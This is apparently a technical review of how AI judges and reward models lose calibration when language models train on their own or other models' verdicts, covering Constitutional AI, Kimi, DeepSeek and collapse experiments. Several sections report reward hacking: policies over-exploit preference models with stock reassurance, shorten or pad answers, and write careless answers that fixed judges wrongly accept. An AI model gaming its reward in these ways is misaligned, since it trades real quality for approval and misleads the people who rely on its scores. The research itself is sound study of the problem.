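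| Label | Easy cases | Hard cases | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 99.9% | 97% | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Clamped to 40–60% | 60% | 60% | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Relabelled | 90% | 60% | 0 | 0.71 | 0.15 |

Clamping makes an overconfident judge underconfident, since 78% of all verdicts are right and every label is now 60%. The ECE hardly improves, and the AUROC falls to chance because the labels no longer separate easy cases from hard ones. The small difference between 97% and 99.9% contained useful information, which a correction fitted to cases with known answers could have used.

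When nearly every raw probability is close to 0 or 1, clamping is equivalent to taking a hard label from the judge and replacing 1 with 0.6 and 0 with 0.4, a technique called label smoothing. The resulting label records only which response the judge preferred.

The preference model can recover some of the detail lost to clamping by comparing many pairs. If the judge prefers the more polite answer in a share $f$ of similar comparisons, the average clamped label for the more polite answer is $0.4+0.2f$. This is 60% if the judge always prefers that answer and 55% if it does so three times in four. The preference model can therefore learn that one quality matters more consistently than another, but not that the judge was unsure about a particular pair.

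The better results at 40 to 60% are weak evidence that calibrated labels help. If the judge was right about 80% of the time, the wider range would have been closer to calibrated, yet the narrower one did better. Narrow labels more likely helped by weakening the reward. They may also have shifted the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness, since the same preference model learned helpfulness from human labels, and *Constitutional AI* doesn't describe clamping those. The paper contains no experiment that would separate these explanations.

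### Over-training with reasonable labels

Soft and clamped labels did not prevent the policy from exploiting the preference model. With too much training, the policy became overly harsh in response to harmful prompts, or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its replies. Bai and colleagues call this Goodharting, after the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory answers, which seemed to improve the behaviour.

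A small, well-calibrated preference is enough to cause the problem. Suppose that adding a reassuring sentence gives an answer a predicted 55% chance of beating the same answer without it, a score difference of 0.20, and that readers really do prefer it 55% of the time. At its optimum, reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength $\beta$ multiplies the odds of writing the sentence by $e^{0.20/\beta}$. If 10% of answers contain the sentence before training, about 45% will afterward at $\beta=0.1$, and practically all will at $\beta=0.01$, including those where it sounds absurd.

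The preference model may also be less well calibrated than its labels. Bai and colleagues note from their earlier work that preference models become less calibrated at high scores. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards those scores. They suggest updating the preference model with new AI labels as the policy changes, but leave this to future work.

### How far this was from a self-judging loop

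In its original form, Constitutional AI did not train the judge on its own verdicts, though it is often mentioned together with self-rewarding models. The feedback model was separate, and its weights did not change during training, so its confidence stayed the same. The policy wrote one set of answer pairs, the feedback model labelled them once, and the preference model then stayed fixed during reinforcement learning.

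People also judged about 43% of the comparisons in the preference model's training data, and they wrote the principles and worked examples in the judging prompt. The helpful assistant that produced the rewritten answers, and later the written reasoning, had learned from human feedback. So the experiments show how to treat a judge's probabilities in one round of labelling, but not what happens to those probabilities when the judge trains on them.

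The policy and the feedback model were still not fully separate. Both were language models from the same company with similar pretraining, so they probably shared some mistakes. Keeping the judge's weights fixed stops its errors from growing but doesn't remove them.

### Using the judge's score as the reward

Bai and colleagues put a preference model between the judge and the policy. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee and colleagues removed it in one version of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), called direct RLAIF or d-RLAIF. The judge rates a single answer on a numerical scale, and this rating is the reward. Agnihotri and Kapoor classify d-RLAIF as uncalibrated in a comparison of reward methods.

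The rating comes from the token probabilities. Instead of taking the most likely score, the software can average over all possible scores $k$:

$$r(y)=\sum_k k\,P(k\mid y).$$

Averaging the possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, keeps part of the judge's uncertainty. A judge that gives equal probability to 7 and 8 produces a score of 7.5, so answers of similar quality rarely tie. But the average doesn't show how far apart the possible scores were. On a ten-point scale, a judge that puts all its probability on 6 and a judge that splits it equally between 2 and 10 produce the same reward.

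An advantage of direct scoring is that the judge can rate the answers the policy is writing now, with no preference model to go out of date. But direct scoring also makes calibration more important. A preference model averages over many noisy labels before they affect the policy, while in direct scoring every error in the size of a score enters training directly. Suppose the reward is the probability that an answer is good, and the right values are 70% for A and 50% for B. At $\beta=0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{2}$, or about 7. If the judge overconfidently gives A 95%, the ranking stays the same but the factor rises to $e^{4.5}$, or about 90.

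### Self-judging in Kimi K2

Some developers have since moved closer to a true self-judging loop. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes how Moonshot AI trained a model partly on its own comparisons. Moonshot used external rewards for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model compared its own answers in pairs and ranked them.

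The model judged answers using rubrics, in a role Moonshot calls the critic. Some rubrics listed general qualities, such as clarity and conversational fluency. Others banned tricks that might win the critic's approval without improving the answer, such as opening with praise for the user's question. People wrote further rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. The critic could weigh most of these criteria against its own preferences.

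Moonshot used outside information to train the critic in two ways. It first trained the critic on existing preference data, and then, during reinforcement learning, kept updating it using the policy's answers to tasks with checkable solutions. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* says that in this process the critic "continuously recalibrates its evaluation standards". The description doesn't compare the critic's confidence with its accuracy, so this isn't calibration in the statistical sense. Training on checked answers can improve a critic's judgments of correctness, and perhaps its estimates of its own reliability on similar tasks. Whether it also improves the critic's confidence estimates when comparing two poems is an open question, and the report's account of the critic includes no measurement of this.

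The learning rule makes the size of the reward important. For each prompt, K2's training samples several answers $y_i$ and minimises the average of

$$\left(r(x,y_i)-\bar r(x)-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^2,$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean reward for the prompt, $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the previous policy and $\tau$ controls how far the policy may move. The term for an answer reaches zero when the log of its change in probability equals $(r-\bar r)/\tau$. Twice the reward advantage therefore asks for twice the change in log-probability. Moonshot doesn't explain how it converts the critic's pairwise verdicts into $r$. If it simply counts wins, a narrow verdict and an obvious one contribute the same amount.

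K2's rubrics also discouraged phrases such as "I might be wrong" in the model's answers and rewarded direct, decisive wording. Moonshot acknowledges that the model may therefore overstate its certainty, and suggests that future rubrics could handle "calibrated uncertainty" more finely. Reward models had already learned to favor confident wording without written rules that rewarded it.

### The judge inside DeepSeek's models

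The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also describes having the model judge its own answers to open-ended questions, with voting. It reports that the judge's accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference judgments, was 87.0% for single verdicts and 89.6% for a majority vote of six. The gain was largest on reasoning, where accuracy rose from 84.3% to 89.2%.

The split of the six votes could have served as a rough measure of the judge's confidence, but the RewardBench figures measure accuracy alone.

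DeepSeek combined the two roles more fully in its next generation. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), it stopped using conventional reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The policy now acts as a "generative reward model", which evaluates answers using rubrics and can reason as it does so. DeepSeek also trains the judging with reinforcement learning, so the same network learns to write and judge together. DeepSeek reports "highly robust scoring" from only a small set of human annotations.

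The report doesn't specify what reward the judge receives for a good judgment, and this could matter a great deal for its confidence. Suppose the judge earns 1 when its verdict matches a human label and 0 otherwise, and that 70% of people prefer A. If the judge picks A with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p,$$

which is highest at $p=1$. Training on real human labels would then still push a 70% verdict towards 100%, because the reward counts only whether the verdict was right. Human annotations prevent this only if the reward also depends on how confident the judge was.

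In DeepSeek's final training step, the released model learns to match the output probabilities of more than ten specialist models, each trained with reinforcement learning in an area such as mathematics or coding. A calibration figure for the judge in one specialist's training would therefore not necessarily hold for the released model.

### Do developers report their judges' calibration?

Agnihotri and Kapoor state that none of the reports on Kimi K2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4 shows whether the judge's scores are calibrated. They offer a calibrated judge of their own, so they have an interest in making this claim, but the K2 and V4 reports support it. Both reports explain where the judge's criteria come from and how the judge learns, but neither compares the judge's confidence with how often its verdicts are right.

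Their argument misleadingly cites the K2 report's mention of better handling of calibrated uncertainty as future work. That remark concerns the rubrics' bias against answers that express doubt, but they make it sound like an admission about the judge's scores. A policy can learn to hedge appropriately while its judge remains overconfident, and the reverse is also possible.

*Kimi K3* (2026) introduces a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, which Moonshot trained with reinforcement learning. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, its judge writes a rubric for the task and then ranks the candidate answers in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

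A tournament makes it harder to say how confident the judge is in the final result. In a knockout among eight answers, if the best answer has a 70% chance of winning each comparison, it must win three in a row and so comes first only about 34% of the time. Even if the judge is perfectly calibrated on every comparison, a training step that treats the overall winner as 70% certain would overstate its chance of winning by a factor of about two.

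Moonshot and DeepSeek may well have checked their judges' confidence internally without publishing the figures. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists K2, DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Qwen3 among the systems that use rubric-like criteria in training or data preparation, and notes that their reports often document the practice only in part.

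## What happens to confidence when self-training runs for many rounds?

The evidence on many rounds of self-training comes from academic experiments with small models, because there are no calibration figures from the developers. These experiments mostly test mathematics and general knowledge, where confidence is easy to check, so they measure a model's confidence in its answers, not in its preference judgments.

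### Revising answers without retraining

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Huang and colleagues tested whether self-improvement makes models overconfident. They ran Llama-2-7B-chat and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which reasons step by step, on all 57 subjects of MMLU. In each round, the model wrote feedback on its own answer and then revised the answer. In some versions, the model first reasoned for up to 128 or 512 tokens.

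Each round in this study is another pass through the prompts and doesn't change the model's weights. The fine-tuned versions trained once, on an existing dataset of self-corrections, before going through the same prompts. The results therefore mostly show the effect of a model rereading its own feedback rather than training on its own verdicts.

By the fifth round, both models were right less often when they were highly confident. The abstract describes a steady increase in expected calibration error (ECE), but in the detailed results the DeepSeek model's ECE started high and stayed high. Llama 2's accuracy fell over the rounds with basic prompting, which raises ECE even if confidence stays the same. The size of the change is less believable than its direction because the ECE values are suspiciously large, up to 0.7 for Llama 2 and higher for the DeepSeek model. An overconfident model with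 an ECE of 0.7 can be right at most 30% of the time, and guessing among MMLU's four options gives 25%.

Compared with basic prompting, fine-tuning made Llama 2 more accurate and lowered its expected calibration error (ECE), but it gave the DeepSeek model the lowest accuracy of any version and one of the highest ECEs. Huang and colleagues suspect that the dataset suited the weaker model better.

They also tried temperature scaling, with a small extra network that predicts the temperature for each task. They applied it once before the first round, once after the last, or at the end of every round. In the abstract they call calibration in every round the most effective, but in the introduction they favour a single calibration at the end. The results support the single calibration at the end, which gave a much lower ECE than either alternative. For Llama 2, the other two schedules did worse than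 no calibration.

A temperature fitted at the start would naturally go out of date. The failure of repeated calibration is harder to explain, because that schedule also ends with a calibration step. Huang and colleagues suggest that the alternating rounds of self-improvement weaken the effect of calibration, but they don't test this. The comparison covers only basic prompting, so it is weak evidence about when to calibrate a model whose weights are changing.

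### Five rounds of training on one's own answers

In each of five rounds, Sumit and colleagues had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 general-knowledge questions, then trained it on its own answers with no judge or filter. They tested it on 600 multiple-choice questions. Before self-training, the model was right on only 57.3% of them but had an average confidence of 96.3%, which left little room for confidence to rise. They therefore first fitted a temperature of about 10.5, which lowered ECE to 0.074, and kept that temperature for the later rounds.

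After five rounds, accuracy was 56.7% and AUROC had gone from 0.711 to 0.704, a change within the noise. But average confidence was now 4.9 points above accuracy, and accuracy among the most confident fifth of answers had fallen from 86.7% to 80.0%. If a judge changed in the same way, a loop that kept only its most confident verdicts would keep more mistakes.

The model's written answers changed much more than its multiple-choice confidence. Their average entropy per token fell by 60% between the first and last sets of training answers. Truncated sampling contributed to this, because the sampler automatically took the most likely token at 73% of steps at the start and 90% at the end. A sharper model produced more one-sided training data, which sharpened it further. In a single run without truncation, where the model trained on each answer only once, entropy stayed flat, which agrees with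 the zero-gradient argument.

### When the reward rises and accuracy falls

Adding a reward for agreement raises confidence by design. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with the majority-vote reward on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 math problems, and compared it with training on the true answers. At first, majority voting matched or beat training on the true answers on three sets of competition problems. Then its test scores fell while its reward kept rising. The reward also became less accurate, matching the reward that a check against the true answer would have given less often.

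He and colleagues don't report ECE, but their average majority-vote reward measures the model's confidence as estimated by repeated sampling. It is the share of samples that agree with the model's most common answer. If that share rises while the most common answer is right less often, the model is becoming overconfident. At the extreme, all samples give the same answer and earn the full reward, so the reward is accurate only on problems where that answer is right. He and colleagues define collapse as a reward accuracy below 1%, at which point the model is almost certain of answers that are nearly always wrong.

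Better settings delayed the decline but did not prevent it. The researchers tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size, the penalty for diverging from the reference model and the number of samples for five rewards. Results eventually got worse under nearly every setting, and even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the data.

Results depended heavily on the starting model. Llama 3.1 8B collapsed by step 40, and Qwen2.5-1.5B had a reward accuracy near zero by step 200. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, from the same family as Qwen2.5-1.5B, kept its reward accuracy above 80% throughout. He et al. attribute the differences to how well a model's confidence tracks correctness before training. This fits their single-problem runs, which mostly strengthened the model's initial answer, whether right or wrong. Models that collapsed later also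 gained more from ordinary training on true answers, so they propose using the collapse step as a low-compute test of a model before compute-intensive training.

Training on true answers can also make a model overconfident, so it isn't a calibrated baseline. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) traces overconfidence to the structure of reinforcement learning that rewards whole responses for being correct. Part of the rise in confidence when a model trains on its own judgments may therefore come from reinforcement learning itself. Self-assigned rewards can also strengthen wrong answers as readily as right ones.

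### Three patterns of failure

All five rewards in He and colleagues' study favour confident answers, but they fail in different ways. Models trained with majority voting or self-certainty, which rewards token probabilities that are far from uniform, declined slowly and did not collapse within one pass through the data.

The probability reward made answers shorter. It multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in a response, so every extra token lowers the reward. A 10-token response in which each token has a probability of 90% gets a reward of 0.35, while a 100-token response with the same probabilities gets 0.00003. The model can therefore raise its reward by leaving out its reasoning.

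Two rewards based on entropy had the opposite effect and led to repetition. Both average over tokens, so adding predictable text improves the score. Suppose a 20-token solution has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token. If the model adds 80 tokens of repeated text with log-probabilities near zero, the average rises to about −0.1, although the solution is no better.

A judge that outputs only "A" or "B" can't shorten or pad its verdict, so of these three patterns only the slow decline applies to it directly. A judge that reasons first could fail in any of the three ways. It might drop its reasoning or pad it with stock phrases that make the verdict more predictable.

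### Small training sets

The number of training problems also affected stability. He and colleagues trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems for 600 steps each, with 32 problems per step. Training was stable with 32 or 128 problems, but with 512 or more, the reward stopped tracking true accuracy. This is surprising because the model trained on each problem 600 times in the smallest set and only about 38 times in the set of 512. He and colleagues suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model's divergence from its starting point was 0.057 with 32 problems and about twice that with 512.

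A model can have stable test scores and still be poorly calibrated. In the run on 32 problems that the model mostly got wrong, its confidence on them was approaching 100% with an accuracy of zero, while its scores elsewhere improved. Training a preference judge on a few comparisons might likewise do little harm elsewhere, but its confidence in those comparisons would become meaningless.

### Why rewarding wrong answers does the most harm

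Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, separate three properties of a self-assigned reward. For $G$ answers to a question, let $r_i$ be the reward used in training, $r_i^*$ the correct reward and $\tilde r_i$ the reward that the policy's own vote would give. Two of the measures are

$$\rho_{\text{noise}}=\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-r_i^*|,\qquad \rho_{\text{selfbias}}=1-\frac1G\sum_i|r_i-\tilde r_i|.$$

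The noise rate is the average error in the reward. The self-feedback rate is the degree to which the reward follows the policy's own opinion, with 1 meaning that it follows it completely. The third measure, the symmetry bias, compares too little reward for right answers with too much reward for wrong ones:

$$\rho_{\text{symbias}}=\frac{\text{under-reward}}{\text{over-reward}}-\frac{a}{1-a},$$

where $a$ is the share of answers that are right. If errors were equally likely on right and wrong answers, it would be zero. A negative value means that the errors lean towards rewarding wrong answers.

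Suppose a policy always gives the same answer to a given question and is right on 60% of questions. Majority voting then gives every answer a reward of 1. Over all questions, the noise rate is 0.4, the self-feedback rate is 1 and the symmetry bias is $0-1.5=-1.5$. The noise rate equals the calibration error because the policy is 100% consistent and 60% accurate.

To separate the effects of the three properties, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on 375,000 arithmetic problems, starting from correct rewards and adding errors of a chosen kind. More noise lowered the final accuracy, and enough of it made training collapse. At a fixed noise rate, errors that followed the policy's own predictions did more harm than errors that didn't, and shifting the errors from over-reward to under-reward improved the final accuracy.

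Their explanation is that under-reward weakens the push towards right answers, while over-reward pushes towards wrong ones. Suppose the model answers a question ten times. Five samples share one wrong answer, three are right and two give other wrong answers. Majority voting rewards the five. If we take away those rewards, all ten samples earn zero, and training changes nothing because the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. If we instead reward the three right answers as well, training still favours the common wrong answer as strongly as the right one.

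A second experiment corrected the rewards during majority-vote training. Without corrections, final accuracy was 57.6%. Correcting 10% of the over-rewards raised it to 66.6%, correcting half raised it to 83.1%, and correcting all of them raised it to 96.0%. Correcting every under-reward raised it to only 74.8%. This comparison exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of error because most errors under majority voting are over-rewards. Correcting half of them may therefore fix more errors than correcting all the under-rewards. The experiment with a fixed noise rate compares the two more fairly.

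The asymmetry does not carry over directly to preference pairs, because choosing the wrong winner over-rewards the worse answer and under-rewards the better one at the same time. In a preference loop, skipping a doubtful pair or giving it a soft label of 0.5 does less harm than training on the wrong winner.

### Pooling several policies

Tan and colleagues' remedy is to have several policies vote together. In the main version, two copies of the same model each write eight answers to a question, and the pooled answers determine the reward. Each answer's reward is close to 1 or 0 when the vote is decisive, and closer to the answer's share of the votes when it is split. Fewer samples of the leading answer also enter training when the vote is split. The two copies train on different questions, which makes them less alike, and the researchers merge the copies' weights at the end.

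The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six sets of mathematics problems, with eight attempts per problem.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 25.7% | 54.8% |
| The model's own judgments | 13.4% | 22.5% |
| Majority vote | 33.0% | 47.1% |
| Best earlier self-rewarding method | 35.3% | 51.2% |
| Pooled policies | 37.5% | 52.8% |
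| True answers | 38.9% | 55.5% |

Pooling scored 2.2 points higher than the best earlier method, which Tan and colleagues report as a relative gain of 6.2%. Its result here was close to that of training on true answers, but not in the arithmetic experiment, where four pooled policies reached 71.5%, compared with 60.4% for the best single policy and 93.2% for training on true answers.

The method closest to a loop in which the model judges its own answers did worst and ended well below the untrained model. But self-judging raised accuracy from 41.5% to 48.3% on the arithmetic problems, and a related model improved by 4 points on a broad test of academic subjects.

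Pooling can't remove errors that the policies share, and the policies begin as identical copies. When the pooled majority was wrong, selecting which samples to train on lowered the noise rate only from 65.5% to 50.5%. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn more generally in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that feedback becomes more vulnerable to miscalibration and correlated errors as it depends less on independent evidence.

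Whether pooling improves calibration is unclear. Tan and colleagues take the lower entropy of the pooled policies as a sign that their rewards are better calibrated, but lower entropy only means that a model is more certain. On the mathematics problems, pooling had an entropy of 0.06 and an accuracy of only 37.5%, while majority voting had an entropy of 0.17 and an accuracy of only 33.0%. To support their claim, they would need to compare confidence with accuracy.

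The second column of the table shows a drawback of self-rewarding that average accuracy does not reflect, and the arithmetic experiment shows it more clearly. Majority voting raised average accuracy from 41.5% to 57.4%, but the share of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 89.2% to 60.2%. On at least 29% of the problems, the model had sometimes produced a right answer but no longer did in any of its 16 attempts.

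### Model collapse in generative training

This loss of less likely answers resembles "model collapse", which Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, define as a degenerative process in which each generation of models learns from data that earlier generations produced. Rare content disappears first. Later, the output has little variety and barely resembles the original data.

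Training a model on its own outputs can introduce error in three ways. A finite sample can miss rare events, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and the training procedure may fail to find the best fit. Sampling error alone is enough to cause collapse, through the same random drift that eventually makes a judge's sampled verdicts stop varying.

In their main language experiment, Shumailov and colleagues repeatedly fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on text that the previous generation of the model had written to continue Wikipedia passages. Its predictions of the original text got worse, but only slightly when they kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation. They generated the text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations, so this experiment also favoured likely text from the start.

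In Shumailov and colleagues' work on model collapse, each model trains on the previous model's output, good or bad, and in their theory the damage comes from accumulated random errors. A self-judging loop differs because a judge selects the answers, which moves the distribution in a consistent direction.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analyse what happens when selection enters the process. The model produces $K$ samples, a fixed Bradley-Terry judge picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. As $K$ grows, each round approaches

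$$p_{t+1}(x)\;\propto\;p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)},$$

where $r$ is the judge's score. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the expected value of $e^{r}$ rises to its maximum and its variance goes to zero. In this limit, $t$ rounds are equivalent to reinforcement learning from human feedback with a penalty strength of $\beta=1/t$, so every additional round loosens the tie to the original model.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated judge gives thorough answers a 60% chance of beating terse ones, and the model starts by writing both equally often. Each round multiplies the odds of a thorough answer by 1.5. After ten rounds, 98% of the answers are thorough, although readers would prefer a terse one 40% of the time. Calibrated judgments don't prevent this collapse, just as they didn't prevent the stock reassurance in Constitutional AI. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) points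 out a further danger, that some of the people choosing the samples may have tastes opposed to the users'.

### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that earlier experiments caused collapse by throwing away old data. They trained small language models on a set of children's stories and had each model write a new set of the same size. The models got worse with each generation when the new stories replaced the old ones, but not when the new stories were added to everything that came before.

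For linear regression, they prove how large the difference is. If $E$ is the error of the first model, the error after $n$ generations is

$$E_{\text{replace}}=nE,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=E\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{i^2}\;\le\;\frac{\pi^2}{6}E\approx1.64E.$$

After ten generations, replacing the data gives 10 times the original squared error, while accumulating it gives 1.55 times. The data from generation $i$ make up only $1/i$ of the total when they arrive, so their random error adds only $1/i^2$ of the original squared error. In a separate test, a growing dataset slowed the models' decline but did not stop it when the researchers filled the dataset entirely with new synthetic stories.

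*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) seems to contradict this because it defines collapse differently. It proves that collapse generally persists in mixed data unless the synthetic share shrinks to nothing, but it counts any lasting loss relative to training on real data alone as collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count it as collapse only if the error keeps growing, so an error that levels off at 1.64 times the original meets the first definition but not the second. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that a fixed share of real data is enough to avoid runaway errors but isn't necessary, because errors also stay bounded when synthetic data accumulate and the real share goes to zero.

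### What carries over to preference judgments

The analogy is exact for a judge that trains on sampled verdicts, as long as each comparison has its own probability. In that case, keeping the old labels stops the drift to certainty. Suppose 70% of people prefer A, and the loop starts with 20 human labels for that comparison and adds 20 sampled verdicts each round. The same sum of $1/i^2$ limits the standard deviation of the judge's probability around the true 70% to about 13 percentage points, however many rounds follow.

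With hard labels, the errors all go in the same direction, so they don't average out. If 70% of the original human labels favour A and every round adds an equal number of hard labels for A, the share favouring A rises to 85% after one round and 97% after nine. Accumulating labels only slows this rise. Keeping human labels at half of the data in every round would hold the share at 85%, still 15 points too high. To stay within 5 points of the truth, the data would need to be at least 83% human labels. Yuan and colleagues' loop used hard labels and trained each new model only on the latest pairs, so it had neither soft labels nor accumulated data as protection.

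Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave to future work the two cases most relevant here, human filtering of generated data (as in RLHF) and text generated at temperature 0. Ferbach and colleagues show that, for selected data, mixing in real data keeps the drift bounded, but the model no longer settles on the real distribution. In the example with thorough and terse answers, training each round on half original data and half selected answers would stop the rise at about 59% instead of letting it approach 100%. This protects the variety of the policy's answers but does not correct a judge's confidence.

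To measure how original data affect confidence, Sumit and colleagues replaced half of the model's own answers in each round with reference answers from the original datasets. After five rounds, accuracy was 56.9%, almost the same as without the reference answers. But measured with the starting temperature, average confidence was now 19 points below accuracy. Without that temperature, the model looked better calibrated than at the start, with an ECE 0.072 lower, because it had begun so overconfident that any loss of confidence would have looked like an improvement.

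## Does a judge calibrated at the start stay calibrated as the answers change?

A judge can lose its calibration in two ways while it trains a policy. Its weights can change, so that it assigns different probabilities to the same answers. The policy can also begin to write different answers, so that the judge's 80% verdicts are right more or less often than before, even if its weights stay the same. In a self-judging loop, both happen at once. To isolate the effect of the changing answers, researchers keep the judge fixed.

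*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) makes a similar distinction for people who use judges to compare systems. The same score can mean different things for different policies, or its meaning can drift over time. Each training step produces a slightly different policy, so the first problem can arise even if the judge's weights never change.

In *J-Zero*, Chu, Jeon and colleagues (2026) trained a judge alongside the policy, and the policy did better than with a fixed judge. They ordered the judge's training pairs by how the answers were produced, not by the judge's own scores. But the judge learned from hard labels, so this result is not evidence of better calibration.

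In nearly all the fixed-judge experiments, the judge and the policy are different models. Some judges classify answers as correct or incorrect, and others rate an answer's quality or compare it with another answer. Any calibration failure in these experiments is also a danger for a self-judging loop, because its policy also learns to write answers that the judge scores highly. Finding that a fixed judge stays calibrated is weaker evidence about self-judging, where every update also changes the judge.

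### How training spoils a calibrated score

In this made-up example, a judge scores 1,000 answers before training and another 1,000 afterwards.

| Kind of answer | Judge's score | Share right | Number before | Number after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 80% | 90% | 500 | 500 |
| Fluent but careless | 80% | 30% | 100 | 500 |
| Muddled | 20% | 20% | 400 | 0 |

Before training, the judge is perfectly calibrated. It gives 600 answers a score of 80%, and 480 of them are right. It overrates the careless answers and underrates the sound ones, but the errors cancel out.

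Training rewards high scores, so the muddled answers disappear. The policy cannot easily write more sound answers, but it can write more answers that are fluent but careless. After training, every answer scores 80%, but only 60% are right. The average score has risen by 24 points and accuracy by 4, although the judge still gives each kind of answer the same score as before. If the policy had replaced the muddled answers with sound and careless ones in the original ratio of five to one, the judge would have stayed calibrated. Its calibration fails because training raises the share of the errors it overrates.

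A change in the mix of problems can have the same effect, even if the kinds of answer stay the same. Suppose a judge scores one answer to each of 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. It gives every easy answer 90%, and 95 are right. It gives only ten of the hard answers 90%, and four of those are right. So 99 of the 110 answers scored 90% are right, which is 90%. After training, the policy's answer to every hard problem also scores 90%. If 40% of these hard answers are right, as before, then 135 of the 200 answers scored 90% are right, or 67.5%.

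### Small policies against fixed judges

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran this kind of experiment on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A fixed judge read each problem and solution, without the reference answer, and replied "yes" or "no" to whether the final answer was correct. Before training, Wang used samples from both policies to fit two constants per judge that turned the log-odds of "yes" into a calibrated probability. The policies then trained for 150 to 250 steps with that probability as their only reward.

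For each pairing of judge and policy, Wang set the acceptance threshold at the score that 80% of correct answers reached before training. Any later answer at or above that threshold counted as accepted. The table gives the results for the 0.5B policy, which solved 33% of held-out problems at the start.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before | Wrong answers accepted, steps 101–150 | Held-out accuracy, step 150 |
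|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 1B | 43% | 99% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45% | 99% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 27% | 86% | 25% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 45% | 91% | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 27% | 89% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 16% | 47% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28% | 76% | 30% |

The results for the 1.5B policy were similar. The share of its wrong answers that the 7B Qwen judge accepted rose from 22% to 54%, while the policy's accuracy stayed at 61%. Average held-out accuracy did not rise by more than about 4 points at any checkpoint in any of the 12 pairings.

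The early rise in accuracy on the training samples was mostly sharpening rather than learning. After 50 steps under the 3B Qwen judge, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy's randomly sampled answers had risen by 23 points, but its accuracy when it always chose the likeliest token had risen by only 3.5 points, which is within the noise.

As a control, Wang repeated the training with a reward for correct answers. This raised the 1.5B policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the judge's reward explains that policy's lack of progress. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points, too few to distinguish from zero, so it might not have improved much in such a short run under any reward.

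The wrong answers that the judges came to accept contained ordinary mistakes. In one, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then gave the total as 31. The 7B judge scored this answer 0.82. Among 220 accepted answers that had counted as wrong, 127 went wrong in planning the calculation and 54 in the arithmetic. The policies were already making such mistakes before training. For example, the 0.5B policy had written two wrong solutions to a problem about city populations, which the 3B Qwen judge scored 0.15 and 0.32. By step 22 it had written another wrong solution, which scored 0.68.

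Wang reports no ECE during training, and acceptance is only an indirect measure of calibration. With the 0.5B policy and the 3B Qwen judge, a score of 0.24 was enough for acceptance, so a judge that gave every answer 25% when a quarter of them were right would accept everything and still be calibrated. The 1B judge is unlikely to have been calibrated, since it accepted essentially all held-out answers when 2% were right, but the size of its calibration error is unknown.

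It is also unclear what makes a judge vulnerable. One theory is that vulnerability depends on the gap in ability between judge and policy, and another is that it depends on the judge's own ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Judges with a higher AUROC before training ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, with a rank correlation of −0.69. Larger judges did better within each family, but size alone is a poor guide across families, as the three largest judges in the table show. The data cannot formally separate the two theories, because the gap is measured using the same AUROC and the 12 pairings share judges and policies.

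### A judge that held up better

Agnihotri and Kapoor got a more encouraging result with a larger judge, which their company, FuturixAI, built. It is a version of Qwen3.8-27B with a trained output layer that reads the model's last internal state and returns probabilities for a list of named options. Here the options are "correct" and "incorrect". The judge writes no text. The software asks the question with the options in both orders, averages the two probabilities for "correct" to get $p$, and computes the reward as

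$$r=\sigma\bigl(a\,\operatorname{logit}(p)+b\bigr).$$

The researchers fitted $a$ and $b$ once, on 1,024 labelled answers that four other models had written to mathematics problems. They got $a=1.04$ and $b=-0.56$, so the correction mostly shifts every probability down. For example, a raw 50% becomes 36%.

With these constants fixed, they trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on competition problems and checked the judge's score for all 25,600 answers the policy wrote. The judge's ECE was 0.074. A second judge with the same 27B model, prompt and calibration procedure, but with probabilities taken from the output tokens, had an ECE of 0.141.

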